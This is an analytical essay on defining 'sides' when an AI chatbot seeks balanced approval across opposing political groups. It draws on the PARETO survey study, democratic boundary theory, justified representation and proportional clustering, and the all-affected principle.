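# Who counts as a side when an AI seeks approval from opposing groups

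## Cross-group approval and the questions it leaves open

An AI system is politically neutral when it does not favour one camp over another on contested public questions. If someone asks a chatbot, "Should abortion be legal?", it can argue for one answer, decline to answer, or set out the opposing views side by side. People who ask for a balanced answer usually mean the last of these, which requires a list of the sides to balance that the question does not supply.

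American opinion on abortion can be divided into two sides or four. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a January survey of 8,512 US adults, in which 60% said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 38% said it should be illegal in all or most. Respondents chose from four answers (legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most, illegal in all), and the most common drew only 37%. Someone who would ban every abortion wants a different law from someone who would allow a few, and supporters of legal abortion are divided in the same way. Somebody has to decide whether to count two sides or four before anyone can write a balanced answer.

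Cross-group approval is the aim of giving answers that people in opposing groups all approve of. A side is a group of people who share a position on an issue and whose approval researchers measure separately. The set of sides is the full list of groups whose approval counts on that issue. Cross-group approval does not guarantee absolute neutrality. In *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argued that true neutrality is neither feasible nor universally desirable, partly because people judge it subjectively and partly because training data, algorithms and users all introduce biases. They still thought developers should approximate it. Cross-group approval is probably best seen as one such approximation, with the advantage that anyone who can pay for a survey can check it.

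### Maximum equal approval

The most developed version of cross-group approval began as an essay, *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025). Stray proposed that on a controversial topic, a chatbot should by default give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, provided that the same percentage of each side says so. He called this maximum equal approval. He modeled it on Wikipedia's neutral-point-of-view policy, under which editors try to write an article that all the major participants in a dispute can accept as an accurate account of their views, even though they still disagree with each other.

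*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the idea mathematically for an issue with two sides. For a user's prompt x and a possible response y, s₁(x, y) is the first side's approval of the response and s₂(x, y) is the second side's. Each score could be the percentage of the side that approves or an average rating from 0 to 1.

Some of the responses the chatbot could give are wasteful, because another response would please one side more without pleasing the other any less. The remaining responses form the Pareto frontier, where any change that pleases one side more pleases the other less. A refusal to answer might be perfectly even-handed and still fall well short of the frontier, because both sides would prefer almost any decent summary.

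The frontier still contains lopsided responses, including one that delights the first side and infuriates the second. So the last step is to pick the frontier response with the least imbalance between s₁ and s₂. Stray and colleagues list three functions that could measure imbalance, each of which the rule would minimise:

- the absolute difference, |s₁ − s₂|
- the log ratio, |log(s₁/s₂)|, which penalises proportional gaps, so that 0.2 against 0.1 counts as worse than 0.8 against 0.7
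- the negative of the lower score, −min(s₁, s₂), which amounts to maximin, the rule that picks the answer whose least approving side approves most

In theory, all three functions select the same response. If the frontier is a continuous curve that runs from responses the first side likes better to responses the second side likes better, it must cross the line where s₁ = s₂. It can cross only once, because if it met the line at two points, one would score higher with both sides and the other would not be on the frontier. At the crossing, the difference and the log ratio are both zero. The lower of the two scores is also at its maximum there, because moving along the frontier in either direction lowers one side's score.

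In practice researchers can test only a handful of responses, and the functions can rank them differently. For example, one response might score 0.80 with the first side and 0.62 with the second, while another scores 0.60 and 0.64. Neither scores higher with both sides, so both are on the frontier of the tested responses. The difference and the log ratio rank the second response higher because the gap between its scores is only 0.04. Maximin ranks the first higher because its lower score is 0.62, compared with 0.60 for the second.

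Stray and colleagues base their argument for the standard on conflict mediation, where a mediator stays neutral to keep both parties' trust. They would rather have one information source that everybody trusts than several that hostile groups trust separately. They do not want every AI to be neutral, and they accept that some will be built for advocacy. The standard treats the sides equally for the sake of fairness. Someone choosing the rule without knowing which side they would be on, as in John Rawls's veil of ignorance thought experiment, would have no reason to favor either side. Stray adds that the rule can treat two groups equally without assuming that their views are equally good.

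### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the standard in a survey experiment, published in May 2026 along with a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 contested issues in US politics, including abortion, gun control, the death penalty and student debt. For each issue, they picked one question from past opinion surveys that captured the main disagreement and treated its two answers as the two sides. On abortion, the sides were "legal in all/most cases" and "illegal in all/most cases".

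They then collected ten prompts per issue, nearly all lightly edited Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones on either side. Each prompt received eight responses of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five were default answers, one each from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three following specific instructions. Two argued for opposite sides, and the third was a "balanced" response with a short paragraph for each side, in random order, and a closing line that weighed the trade-offs without choosing.

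The raters were 7,434 people in the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific with quotas for conservatives, moderates and liberals. Each rater received four random issues, stated a position on each, read one response per issue without knowing its origin, and rated it on seven statements such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". They gave 208,152 ratings in total.

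On each of the 20 issues, at least one kind of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced response did best, averaging 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal one. It lay on the frontier for 17 issues and was the maximum-equal-approval response on 60% of all issues, whichever of the three imbalance functions the researchers used. The next-best responses did so on 15%. Four of the five default answers scored higher with liberals than with conservatives, GPT's by the widest margin (0.72 against 0.60). Grok's was nearly even, at 0.61 and 0.60, but it lay on the frontier for only one issue, so another response would usually have scored higher with both sides.

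The researchers converted a five-point scale into numbers, with "neither agree nor disagree" at 0.5 and "agree" at 0.75, and averaged the ratings. A score of 0.60 therefore means that a side's average rating was a little less than halfway from indifference to agreement, not that 60% of the side approved. That is still a striking result for people who disagree about abortion or deportation. Responses written for a participant's own side scored only moderately higher, at about 0.75 on average. Balance lowered approval by less than 0.10 on average, though by more on a few issues, where some participants disapproved of seeing the other side's case at all.

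Limited evidence also supports the link between approval and trust. Participants who approved of a response tended to say that they trusted the AI behind it and would ask it questions themselves. But they gave all these ratings in one twelve-minute survey, about an answer to somebody else's question, so the ratings don't show whether opposed groups would keep relying on the same chatbot for years.

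Developers have released newer models since. The blog post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports at least some leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's responses and 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Two other AI models scored the responses, so the percentages are not directly comparable with approval by human sides, but they do suggest that the lean of a default answer can differ a lot between models. PARETO's figures for particular models will date quickly, but the result for the balanced response may last longer because any of these models could write in that format.

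The study could not test its choice of sides. The balanced response had one paragraph for each of two sides, and raters had to place themselves on one of those sides beforehand. The study therefore averaged the ratings of people who would ban abortion without exception with those of people who would allow it after rape. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed two principal sides for each issue, that there may be more, and that who merits inclusion may itself be in dispute.

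### Three or more sides

The definition also extends to more than two groups, but the result about the three imbalance functions does not. With two sides, the result only needed the frontier to pass from one side's favourites to the other's, but with three, a response that all sides approve equally may not be on the frontier.

A third side might dislike every answer a chatbot could give and score none above 0.2, perhaps because its members regard the whole question as illegitimate. The scores below are invented, and the four responses stand in for everything the chatbot could say.

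| Response | Side 1 | Side 2 | Side 3 | Highest minus lowest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Only D is equal across the three sides. But B gives the third side exactly as much as D does and gives the other two far more, so D is off the frontier. Any fully equal response would also be off the frontier, since it could not score above 0.2 with any side. That leaves A, B and C, and the best of these now depends on the imbalance function. C is best if the measure is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, while B is best under maximin. The choice of function, a technicality with two sides, now determines how much the first two sides should give up for the third and how evenly they should share the loss.

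If the third side is removed, A gets more approval than any other response from both remaining sides, and all three functions select it. Changing the set of sides has moved the "neutral" answer from B or C to A, although everyone's opinions and the available responses are the same.

In PARETO, even a response arguing for the opposing camp averaged 0.47 or 0.48, which is some evidence that a real side would rarely be so hard to please. But those averages cover broad halves of the public, and a small, uncompromising group might well give lower scores. Stray himself guessed that the best equal answer on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

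The same problem can arise without a hostile group. Suppose two sides are opposed and a third, moderate side likes almost any even-handed text. The opposed sides might jointly reach at most 0.65 each, with the moderates at 0.85. A fully equal response would then lower the moderates to 0.65 without helping anyone else, so it would not be on the frontier.

### Four questions about the list

Talk of "who counts as a side" runs together several decisions, and people who agree on one of them can disagree on the next.

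One open question is who belongs in the population. PARETO drew on people in the United States. For a question about abortion law, one could defend a narrower population limited to residents of the state whose law is in question, or a wider one that includes people abroad whose governments or clinics respond to American policy.

Another question is how to divide that population into sides. Using the Pew figures, one could form two groups or four. One could also divide people by their reasons, separating those who object on religious grounds from those who object on other grounds. PARETO's own data show that the division often does not follow party lines.

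It is also unclear what share of a population must hold a position before it counts as a side (the inclusion threshold). The smallest of Pew's four groups, at 11%, would count under a threshold of 10% but not under one of 12.5%. Some cutoff seems unavoidable. Stray thought it might be practical to consider only three to five groups when measuring approval, and wrote that only "significant" positions deserve representation, by which he meant positions that many people hold or, perhaps, that are consequential to many people. Those two criteria could admit quite different groups. The later paper leans towards counting how many people hold a position, and suggests doing so with proportional clustering, a method of choosing representative positions from a distribution of opinions.

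Finally, someone must decide how much weight each side gets. Maximum equal approval gives every side the same weight, whatever its size. With Pew's two camps of 60% and 38%, each member of the smaller camp has about 1.6 times the influence of a member of the larger. With four sides of equal weight, a member of the 11% group has more than three times the influence of a member of the 37% group. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that one might prefer to weight each side's approval by its size. They also address the objection that formal equality between unequal parties merely preserves the status quo. They leave room for exceptions, but reply that equal weight already helps small groups, which are often less powerful, that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from the shared source, and that opponents often disagree about which of them holds the power.

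Baum (2020) drew a similar distinction for the broader project of building an AI that acts on society's aggregate ethical views. He argued that designers of such a system must decide on standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). Standing matches the question of population, and aggregation covers the question of weight. The other two questions, how to draw the sides and how big they must be, arise because cross-group approval sorts people into groups, whereas a method that added up individual ratings would not need sides.

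### The boundary problem

Political theorists have argued for decades over a problem closely related to the question of population. Democracy is rule by the demos, the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. The boundary problem is how to decide who belongs to the demos when a vote on the matter would already require one. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of a local referendum in Stockholm on congestion charges. Only city residents could vote, and many people complained that commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too. A second referendum could settle who votes in the first, but someone would have to decide who votes in the second, and so on without end. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, writes that a bounded democracy apparently "cannot be democratic all the way down".

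The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who belongs to the group that decides. Frederick Whelan, who named this the boundary problem in 1983, argued from the regress that democracy cannot solve it, because a method by which a group makes decisions presupposes the group and so cannot also constitute it. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) quotes him calling the problem "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically". Dahl reached much the same conclusion about the limits of democratic theory.

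Song replies that the circularity is a problem only for someone who thinks of democracy as pure procedure, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter did. He held that every people may define itself as it likes. Dahl had pointed out that, on this view, Britain would have been a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and the exclusion of black citizens in the American South would have been no defect in its democracy. If those conclusions are absurd, democracy must include some value, presumably equality, by which a boundary can be judged wrong without a prior vote. Arrhenius argues similarly, separating democracy as a method of decision from democracy as an ideal about the fair distribution of power. The ideal can be used to rank possible electorates even though the method cannot choose its own voters. This seems right as a reply to Whelan, but it shows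 only that reasons can bear on the choice of a demos, and leaves open which reasons count and who gets to apply them.

Most of this literature concerns membership. *Who Should Decide?* lists the three main answers to who should have a say: everyone a decision affects, everyone subject to it, or everyone who shares a national, social or cultural affinity. Miller objects that such answers are too narrow, since one must also settle where a decision applies and which issues are on the agenda. Even his wider scheme does not cover how to sort the members into camps. An election needs no rule for this, because once it is settled who can vote, voters sort themselves by how they vote, and each vote has equal weight.

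Arrhenius's other example, the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland, shows how counting by side can change the assessment of a vote. The agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the government in London represented the citizens of Great Britain. People could dispute who should have voted. A Unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone, and a nationalist would have called either boundary arbitrary. Counting by side raises a separate issue, because by one estimate 96% of Catholics supported the agreement and only 52% of Protestants did. This gap didn't affect whether the agreement passed, but it would count seriously against it under a standard of equal approval. The size of the gap also depends on dividing voters by religion rather than by age, income or party.

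Developers of a chatbot built for cross-group approval have to choose the population, how to divide it, the threshold and the weights before they can measure whether an answer is balanced. They can't settle who counts as a side by polling the sides, because they would first have to decide whom to poll. Wikipedia's editors face a similar problem when they decide which positions are too marginal for an article, but they can argue it out one article at a time. Stray and colleagues point out that an AI system has to respond to arbitrary questions, including ones for which nobody has yet listed the positions.

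## Counting a position as a side when enough people hold it

The most direct way to list the sides on a new question is to find out what people think and count a position as a side if enough of them hold it. Stray and colleagues favour a version of this rule because it represents "people, not ideas". How plausible or confused a position looks in the abstract does not affect whether it counts.

If neutrality is meant to keep opponents using the same source, it makes sense for a chatbot to cover the disagreements that people actually have. A philosopher could list dozens of coherent positions on abortion, but an answer that covered them all would be very long and mostly about disagreements that nobody has. Meanwhile, a position that most philosophers think is confused might be the sincere view of a fifth of the public, who would notice if a chatbot left it out.

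Headcounts are also easy to check, much easier than a designer's judgement that a position is "reasonable". Pollsters already ask about most big political issues, and PARETO's questions stayed close to theirs, so a critic who thinks the designers overlooked a group can look up its size or run another survey.

The rule also partly spares designers from deciding which views are good. Stray argues that no product designer could define the correct moral stance on every issue in every country. He bases the claim to fair treatment on the equal dignity of the people who hold a view. Stray and colleagues would still make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence, and someone has to judge when an exception applies.

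### Popular belief and reliable sources

Stray's test of significance admits positions that are widely held or perhaps consequential to many people. He applies it to the shape of the earth. Hardly anyone believes that the earth is flat, and a chatbot that hedged on the point with every user would be tiresome. But if the user is a flat-earther, Stray would include the best arguments for a flat earth, because leaving out the user's own view would be disrespectful, and he hopes that the arguments for a round earth would prove more convincing. If an important policy debate depended on the question, perhaps everyone should see the arguments for both positions. So which positions count as sides depends partly on who is asking and why, which a survey of the population can't tell us.

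Wikipedia handles the same problem with a rule called due weight. Editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, and they generally leave out the views of tiny minorities except in articles about those views. The policy expressly excludes the general public's opinion from the measure of prominence. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, gave a rough version of the rule in 2003. He said an editor should be able to support a majority view with commonly accepted reference texts, and to name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. The view of an extremely small minority, he said, doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in a side article, even if it is true and an editor can prove it.

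A headcount and the due-weight rule give the same result for the flat earth, but their results differ when the public disagrees with published experts. If 30% of the public hold a belief that nearly every specialist rejects, they count as a side by headcount, but Wikipedia gives their belief a brief mention or none. A view that dominates the academic journals but has the support of only 2% of the public gets most of the space on Wikipedia, even though it is too unpopular to count as a side by headcount.

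In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia's other co-founder, Sanger, objects to the reliance on sources. He argues that people with different worldviews trust different sources, so editors bias the encyclopedia when they settle which sources are reliable before asking what is neutral. He also thinks that warnings against "false balance" let editors favor some views without regard to how many people hold each one. One of his examples is the article on Yahweh, which presents secular scholars' account of early Israelite religion as fact, although many religious Bible scholars reject it. Sanger accepts that an encyclopedia can't include everything, since "there are many cranks in the world". He therefore needs a cutoff too, but he objects to the people who currently set it.

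His objection seems strongest on questions of value. Specialists have evidence about ancient Israel that most people lack, so a poll would be a poor way to find out what the Israelites believed. Expertise gives much less reason to prefer one answer on whether abortion should be legal. Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing.

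Many disputes mix the two. Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias* reports that Wales intervened over Wikipedia's article on genocide in Gaza because its opening sentence presented a disputed allegation as fact. The article was already locked to editing, and Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* calls it "deeply-sourced". An article can follow its sources closely and still begin with a sentence that one camp will never accept. Stray used the same question to illustrate maximum equal approval. If a headcount decided who was a side, both camps would qualify, whatever the balance of published opinion.

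### Justified representation

A headcount needs a cutoff, and a figure like 5% or 10% looks arbitrary without a justification. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, derive the cutoff from the number of places on the list. If n people share k places equally, any group of n/k people can claim one. With 100 people and four places, a group needs 25 members.

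Justified representation turns this idea into a formal condition. It comes from work on committee elections, and *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies it to choosing which online comments to highlight. Suppose each of n people approves some set of comments. A group is cohesive if all its members approve at least one comment in common. A selection of k comments satisfies justified representation if every cohesive group of at least n/k people has at least one member who approves a selected comment.

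Revel and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without the condition. A platform has six users, three red and three blue, and highlights the three comments with the highest approval from whichever colour approves of them less, which is maximin applied to comments. Only two of the six users approve of any highlighted comment. The other two reds agree with each other on a comment, and so do the other two blues. Each pair is large enough to claim one of the three places (6/3 = 2), but neither gets one. A search for broadly acceptable comments can therefore leave out sizeable groups, so a designer who wants a fair list of sides has to aim for one directly.

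The condition needs no labels such as party or religion, because the approvals themselves define the groups. As Revel and colleagues point out, the relevant groups in a discussion of New York's budget differ from those in a discussion of a basketball game, and the method adapts to each. This makes it suitable for a chatbot that takes questions on any topic.

Justified representation is also rather weak. A group counts as represented if one member approves of something on the list, so in a group of 25, the other 24 could approve of nothing on it. Revel and colleagues cite evidence that the usual algorithms avoid such selections. In their experiments with comments on campus protests, applying the condition increased the number of users who had a comment they approved of.

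Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, describe another gap. If two very popular opinions already satisfy the condition, the other five of seven places can go to any opinions. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, closes the gap by matching every person to one selected opinion, with about n/k people per opinion. If n/k or more people all approve some opinion, at least one of them must be matched to it.

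### Proportionally representative clustering

Approval is a yes or no, but positions can be more or less alike. Someone who would ban abortion with a few exceptions is closer to someone who would ban it outright than to someone who would always allow it. To account for this, *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treats each person as a point in a space of opinions, with a distance d between any two points, then chooses a set X of k representative points, called centres. Stray and colleagues suggest this method for finding the sides of an issue.

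The condition, called proportionally representative fairness, applies to every group S and every whole number ℓ. Let y be the largest distance between any two members of S.

If |S| ≥ ℓn/k, then |{c ∈ X : d(i, c) ≤ y for some i ∈ S}| ≥ ℓ.

This means a group of n/k people must have at least one centre nearby, a group twice that size must have at least two, and so on. How near depends on how closely the group agrees. If its members all hold the same position, y is zero and their centres must be exactly at that position. If their positions are scattered, the centres can be further away.

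That definition allows a centre anywhere in the space. Aziz and colleagues give a second version for cases where the designer must choose centres from a fixed list of candidate positions. If S has at least ℓn/k members, and ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of the candidates lie within some distance y of every member of S, then at least ℓ′ of the chosen centres must lie within y of some member of S.

A fairly simple algorithm always finds a set of centres that meets the condition. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm draws a circle around each candidate position and widens all the circles together. When a circle contains people with a combined weight of at least n/k, that candidate becomes a centre and the people in the circle lose a total weight of n/k. The circles then keep widening until there are k centres.

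This follows because a group of ℓn/k people starts with ℓn/k of weight, and each new centre uses up at most n/k of it. If the group had fewer than ℓ centres nearby when the circles reached radius y, it would still have at least n/k of weight left, which is enough for another centre.

Suppose 100 people hold four positions on abortion, equally spaced along a line. The table shows how many centres the condition guarantees to each position for different values of k.

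| Position | People | k = 3 (threshold 33.3) | k = 4 (threshold 25) | k = 5 (threshold 20) | k = 10 (threshold 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always legal | 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Legal with limits | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Illegal with exceptions | 27 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always illegal | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With k = 4, there are as many places as positions, but the last group still isn't guaranteed a place. The first three groups each use 25 units of weight on a centre of their own, which leaves them with 5, 8 and 2. The ten people who would ban all abortions still have 10, so 25 units remain for the last place. That place goes to the position whose widening circle first covers all the remaining people, which is one of the two in the middle. The algorithm therefore lists "legal with limits" or "illegal with exceptions" twice and leaves out "always illegal". A list of all four positions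 would also satisfy the condition, but the condition doesn't require it.

With k = 10, the last group gets its centre. With k = 3, no position is guaranteed its own centre, because even the largest group falls short of the required size by a fraction of a person. Neighbouring groups can still combine to claim a centre near them. The choice of k therefore determines which positions count as sides, even though the 100 people's views stay the same.

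### Who chooses k

The algorithm does not choose k, so the designer has to. Stray estimates that only three to five groups are practical, because it is difficult to measure approval in many groups at once. If k can't exceed five, the threshold can't fall below 20%. This practical limit on measurement would leave Pew's group of 11% who would ban all abortions without a guaranteed place. To guarantee them one, k would have to be at least 10.

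When opinions bunch together, a designer can get around this by running the algorithm with k = 10 and merging the centres that coincide. In the example, that leaves four distinct sides, which is within Stray's range, and the smallest group is one of them. But if people describe their views in their own words, the ten centres might be ten slightly different positions, and someone would have to decide which count as the same. Hafid and colleagues treat two opinions as near-duplicates when the distance between them falls below a set limit, but the designer has to choose that limit too.

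Their experiments suggest that the best method also depends on k, the number of opinions selected. They compared several methods using discussions among Americans about protest on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on other people's. They counted a question as controversial if five opinions picked at random left more than 20% of participants with nothing they approved of. On these questions, methods based on justified representation did best when they could select only two or three opinions. With somewhat longer lists, a method that spread its choices across the range of opinion sometimes did better than the ordinary and balanced versions of justified representation. Only two questions were controversial, with 105 and 307 participants, and a statistical model had filled in the votes that participants didn't cast. Hafid and colleagues report similar findings from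 a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK where every vote was real, which makes the result more credible.

### How far apart two positions are

The designer also chooses how to measure the distance between positions. They could ask people how similar two positions are, compare the wording of statements, or look at who votes for what. Even with the same votes, the distance depends on the formula. Hafid and colleagues use Hamming distance, the share of people who vote differently on two opinions. The main alternative they discuss, Jaccard distance, ignores everyone who rejects both. They prefer Hamming distance because a vote against an opinion in their data is a real vote and not a blank.

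That is a sensible reason, but the measure can give odd results for small groups. Suppose each of the 100 people in the abortion example approves only of their own position. "Always legal" and "always illegal" then differ in 40 votes, while "always legal" and "legal with limits" differ in 63. By Hamming distance, the two extremes are more alike than the two positions in favour of legal abortion, mainly because most people reject both extremes. By Jaccard distance, all four positions are equally far apart. Real approvals overlap, so the results should be less strange, but two unpopular positions can still look similar just because nearly everyone dislikes them.

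People can also influence the result in their favour by misstating their views, which matters to anyone worried about faked support for a position. Aziz and colleagues prove that, with a fixed list of candidates, no method that meets their condition can always prevent this, even when there are only two centres.

### Equal weight or weight by size

Proportional clustering gives large groups more centres. Aziz and colleagues discuss an example with 10,000 people in one tight cluster and ten clusters of 100 people each, which lie near each other and far from the big one. With 11 centres, the natural proportional result is ten for the big cluster and one for all the small clusters together. That is reasonable for a parliament or a jury, where the outcome depends on how many people vote each way. It makes less sense for a chatbot's answer, because one paragraph can state a view for 10,000 people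 as well as for 100. Ten near-identical paragraphs would take up space that could go to the small clusters.

If each centre counts as a separate side, the effect of near-identical centres depends on how the designer combines the scores. The table below gives invented approval scores for two responses. The ten-centre average (k = 10) assumes that the tenth centre goes to "legal with limits", so the four positions have 3, 4, 2 and 1 centres.

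| Response | Always legal | Legal with limits | Illegal with exceptions | Always illegal | Average of 4 sides | Average of 10 centres | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Response F has the higher average when each position counts once, but E does when each centre counts once, because the extra centres belong to groups that like E. Maximin selects F in both cases. Copying a score can't change the lowest score or the gap between the highest and lowest, and a near-copy would hardly change either.

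Stray and colleagues can consistently use a proportional method to find the sides and then give each side equal weight, provided they merge duplicate centres or use a measure that ignores duplicates. Averaging the scores of all the centres would implicitly weight the sides by size again.

Whether a side of 10% should weigh as much as a side of 60% is a separate question. Weighting by size amounts to averaging approval over the whole population, so each person counts equally. Raising the smaller side's approval by 0.30 then counts the same as raising the larger side's by 0.05. Stray and colleagues mention another option, aiming for approval scores proportional to the sides' sizes. If the larger side scored 0.72, the target for the smaller would be 0.12. Few people in the smaller group would keep trusting a source they rated that low, so this option poorly serves the goal of keeping everyone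 on the same source.

Averaging over the population is easier to defend. It treats people as equals, whereas giving sides equal weight favours the members of small ones. It also makes the threshold much less important. With equal weight and a threshold of 10%, a group of ten people in a hundred has as much say as a group of sixty, but if one of the ten changes their mind, the other nine have no say. If sides are weighted by size and approval is scored from 0 to 1, leaving out nine people in a hundred changes the average approval of any response by at most 0.09.

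An average approval score can be high even when a small side is very dissatisfied, which is what cross-group approval is supposed to prevent. This problem seems likely with AI-written answers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models on summaries of 1,000 opinions from Americans, once about tariffs and once about how AI is changing their lives. Every model represented the opinions of people who said they were in a minority less well than everyone else's. Scoring each side separately and weighting the scores equally would make a shortfall like that obvious, while an average weighted by group size might barely show it.

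Hafid and colleagues take a position between the two. They use the median group to measure how well a selection represents different political groups, because under maximin one very badly served group can force a choice that lowers overall quality. The concern is fair, as the earlier example of a side that disliked every answer showed. But the median of a short list can fail to reflect the group a designer should worry about. Responses E and F both have a median of 0.60, although E leaves the smallest group at 0.20. For a chatbot meant to keep the trust of every side on its list, equal weight with maximin looks like the better default, although it makes the threshold matter a great deal.

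### Small groups with a lot to lose

Counting how many people hold a position leaves out how much it matters to them. Suppose a legislature is considering a ban on a religious practice that 1% of the population follows. Most other people have only a mild opinion about the ban, but the 1% would have to give up part of their religion. They would need k = 100 for a guaranteed place on the list. If their view resembles that of a larger group that opposes the ban on general liberty grounds, the larger group's centre might represent them tolerably well, but their own reasons could easily be left out.

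The second part of Stray's test, that a position be "consequential to many people", doesn't clearly help them, because the ban has serious consequences for only a few. Whether it helps depends on what "many" means. One per cent of American adults is more than two million people, which is many by any ordinary standard, but the n/k threshold depends only on the group's share of the population. The group would pass any threshold if a designer surveyed only the people the ban would affect, but the designer would then be choosing the population by what people stand to lose, and a count of opinions can't justify that choice.

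## Counting everyone with a stake: the all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If a legislature is considering banning a religious practice, for example, its followers have a claim to be heard, however few they are, because the ban would change their lives.

Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Code of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Modern theorists have stated it in several ways:

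- Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that everyone whom a government's decisions affect should have the right to participate in that government.
- Arrhenius wrote in 2005 that the people "relevantly affected" by a decision ought to have influence over it "in some sense".
- Robert Goodin wrote in 2007 that "all affected interests should have a say".
- Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, wrote that a person should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect that person's important interests.

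Dahl's version of the principle covers only governments and grants a full right to take part. Arrhenius's covers any decision, and the influence it grants might be a vote, a veto or just the chance to make a proposal. Fung's extends to companies and charities, so it could apply to an AI developer.

The exclusion of women from voting is one case that makes the principle attractive. Parliaments passed laws that shaped women's lives, but women had no part in making them. Another case is Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the south coast of Sweden. Arrhenius points out that all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant, so Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. Yet the Swedish parliament decided where to build the plant and when to close it, and Danes had hardly any influence.

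Miller observes that other principles can explain such cases too. The laws bound women, so excluding them would also be wrong under a rule that gave a say only to people bound by a law. Barsebäck seems better evidence for the all-affected principle, because the Danes had a great deal at stake in a decision that did not legally bind them.

### Why the circle grows

Dahl soon saw that the principle might include too many people. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that his own people should be able to take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. Goodin turned this worry into an argument.

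If only people actually affected by a decision may vote on it, nobody can tell who is entitled to vote until the vote is over. Fung's example of two neighbouring towns illustrates this. Town A could build a power plant whose fumes would drift into town B. If B's residents vote and block the plant, the decision does them no harm, so they had no right to vote. If they don't vote and A builds the plant, the fumes affect them, so they should have had a vote.

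Goodin proposes to include everyone whom the decision might possibly affect. Because a government could do many things, some of which would affect people on other continents, the principle then requires "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

Arrhenius thinks this goes too far. He imagines a choice between two policies. The first gives group X 10 units of benefit and leaves group Y 10 units worse off. The second gives X 5 units and leaves Y as it was. Compared with the status quo, the choice affects Y only if the first policy wins. Arrhenius instead compares the two policies with each other, so Y has 10 units at stake whichever wins and should have a say. People who would have a stake only in some other choice can be left out.

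This removes the circularity as long as the options are fixed. A legislature sets its own agenda, so if its members were different, it might consider different options, and different people would have something at stake. A chatbot often has less of this problem because the user's question supplies the options. "Should the US tax carbon emissions?" limits them to a tax or no tax, though a broader question like "What should the US do about the climate?" leaves many more open.

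Fung would let the boundary of who gets a say change over time. Towns A and B can govern themselves separately as long as A's decisions don't harm B, but once A starts to build polluting plants, B's residents gain a claim to influence A's decisions. A developer could likewise revise its list of sides as evidence of new effects came in, though the revision would come too late for the first people harmed.

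Neither reply keeps the group small on every question. People all over the world have a stake in American climate policy, so the group for a US carbon tax would still be global.

### The policy and the chatbot's answer

Governments decide deportation policy, while a chatbot's developer decides how it answers questions about deportation. Someone may have a much stronger claim to a say in one of these decisions than in the other.

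Fung applies the principle to organisations and their patterns of decisions. A single answer hardly affects anyone except the user who reads it, but a developer's way of answering a question may reach millions of people. Stray cites an experiment from early 2024 in which political conversations with several language models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone. The experiment measured stated intentions, not votes, and its result may not carry over to balanced answers, because the models could share their own "subjective thoughts". Still, the result makes it plausible that chatbots' answers affect elections, and therefore people who never use a chatbot.

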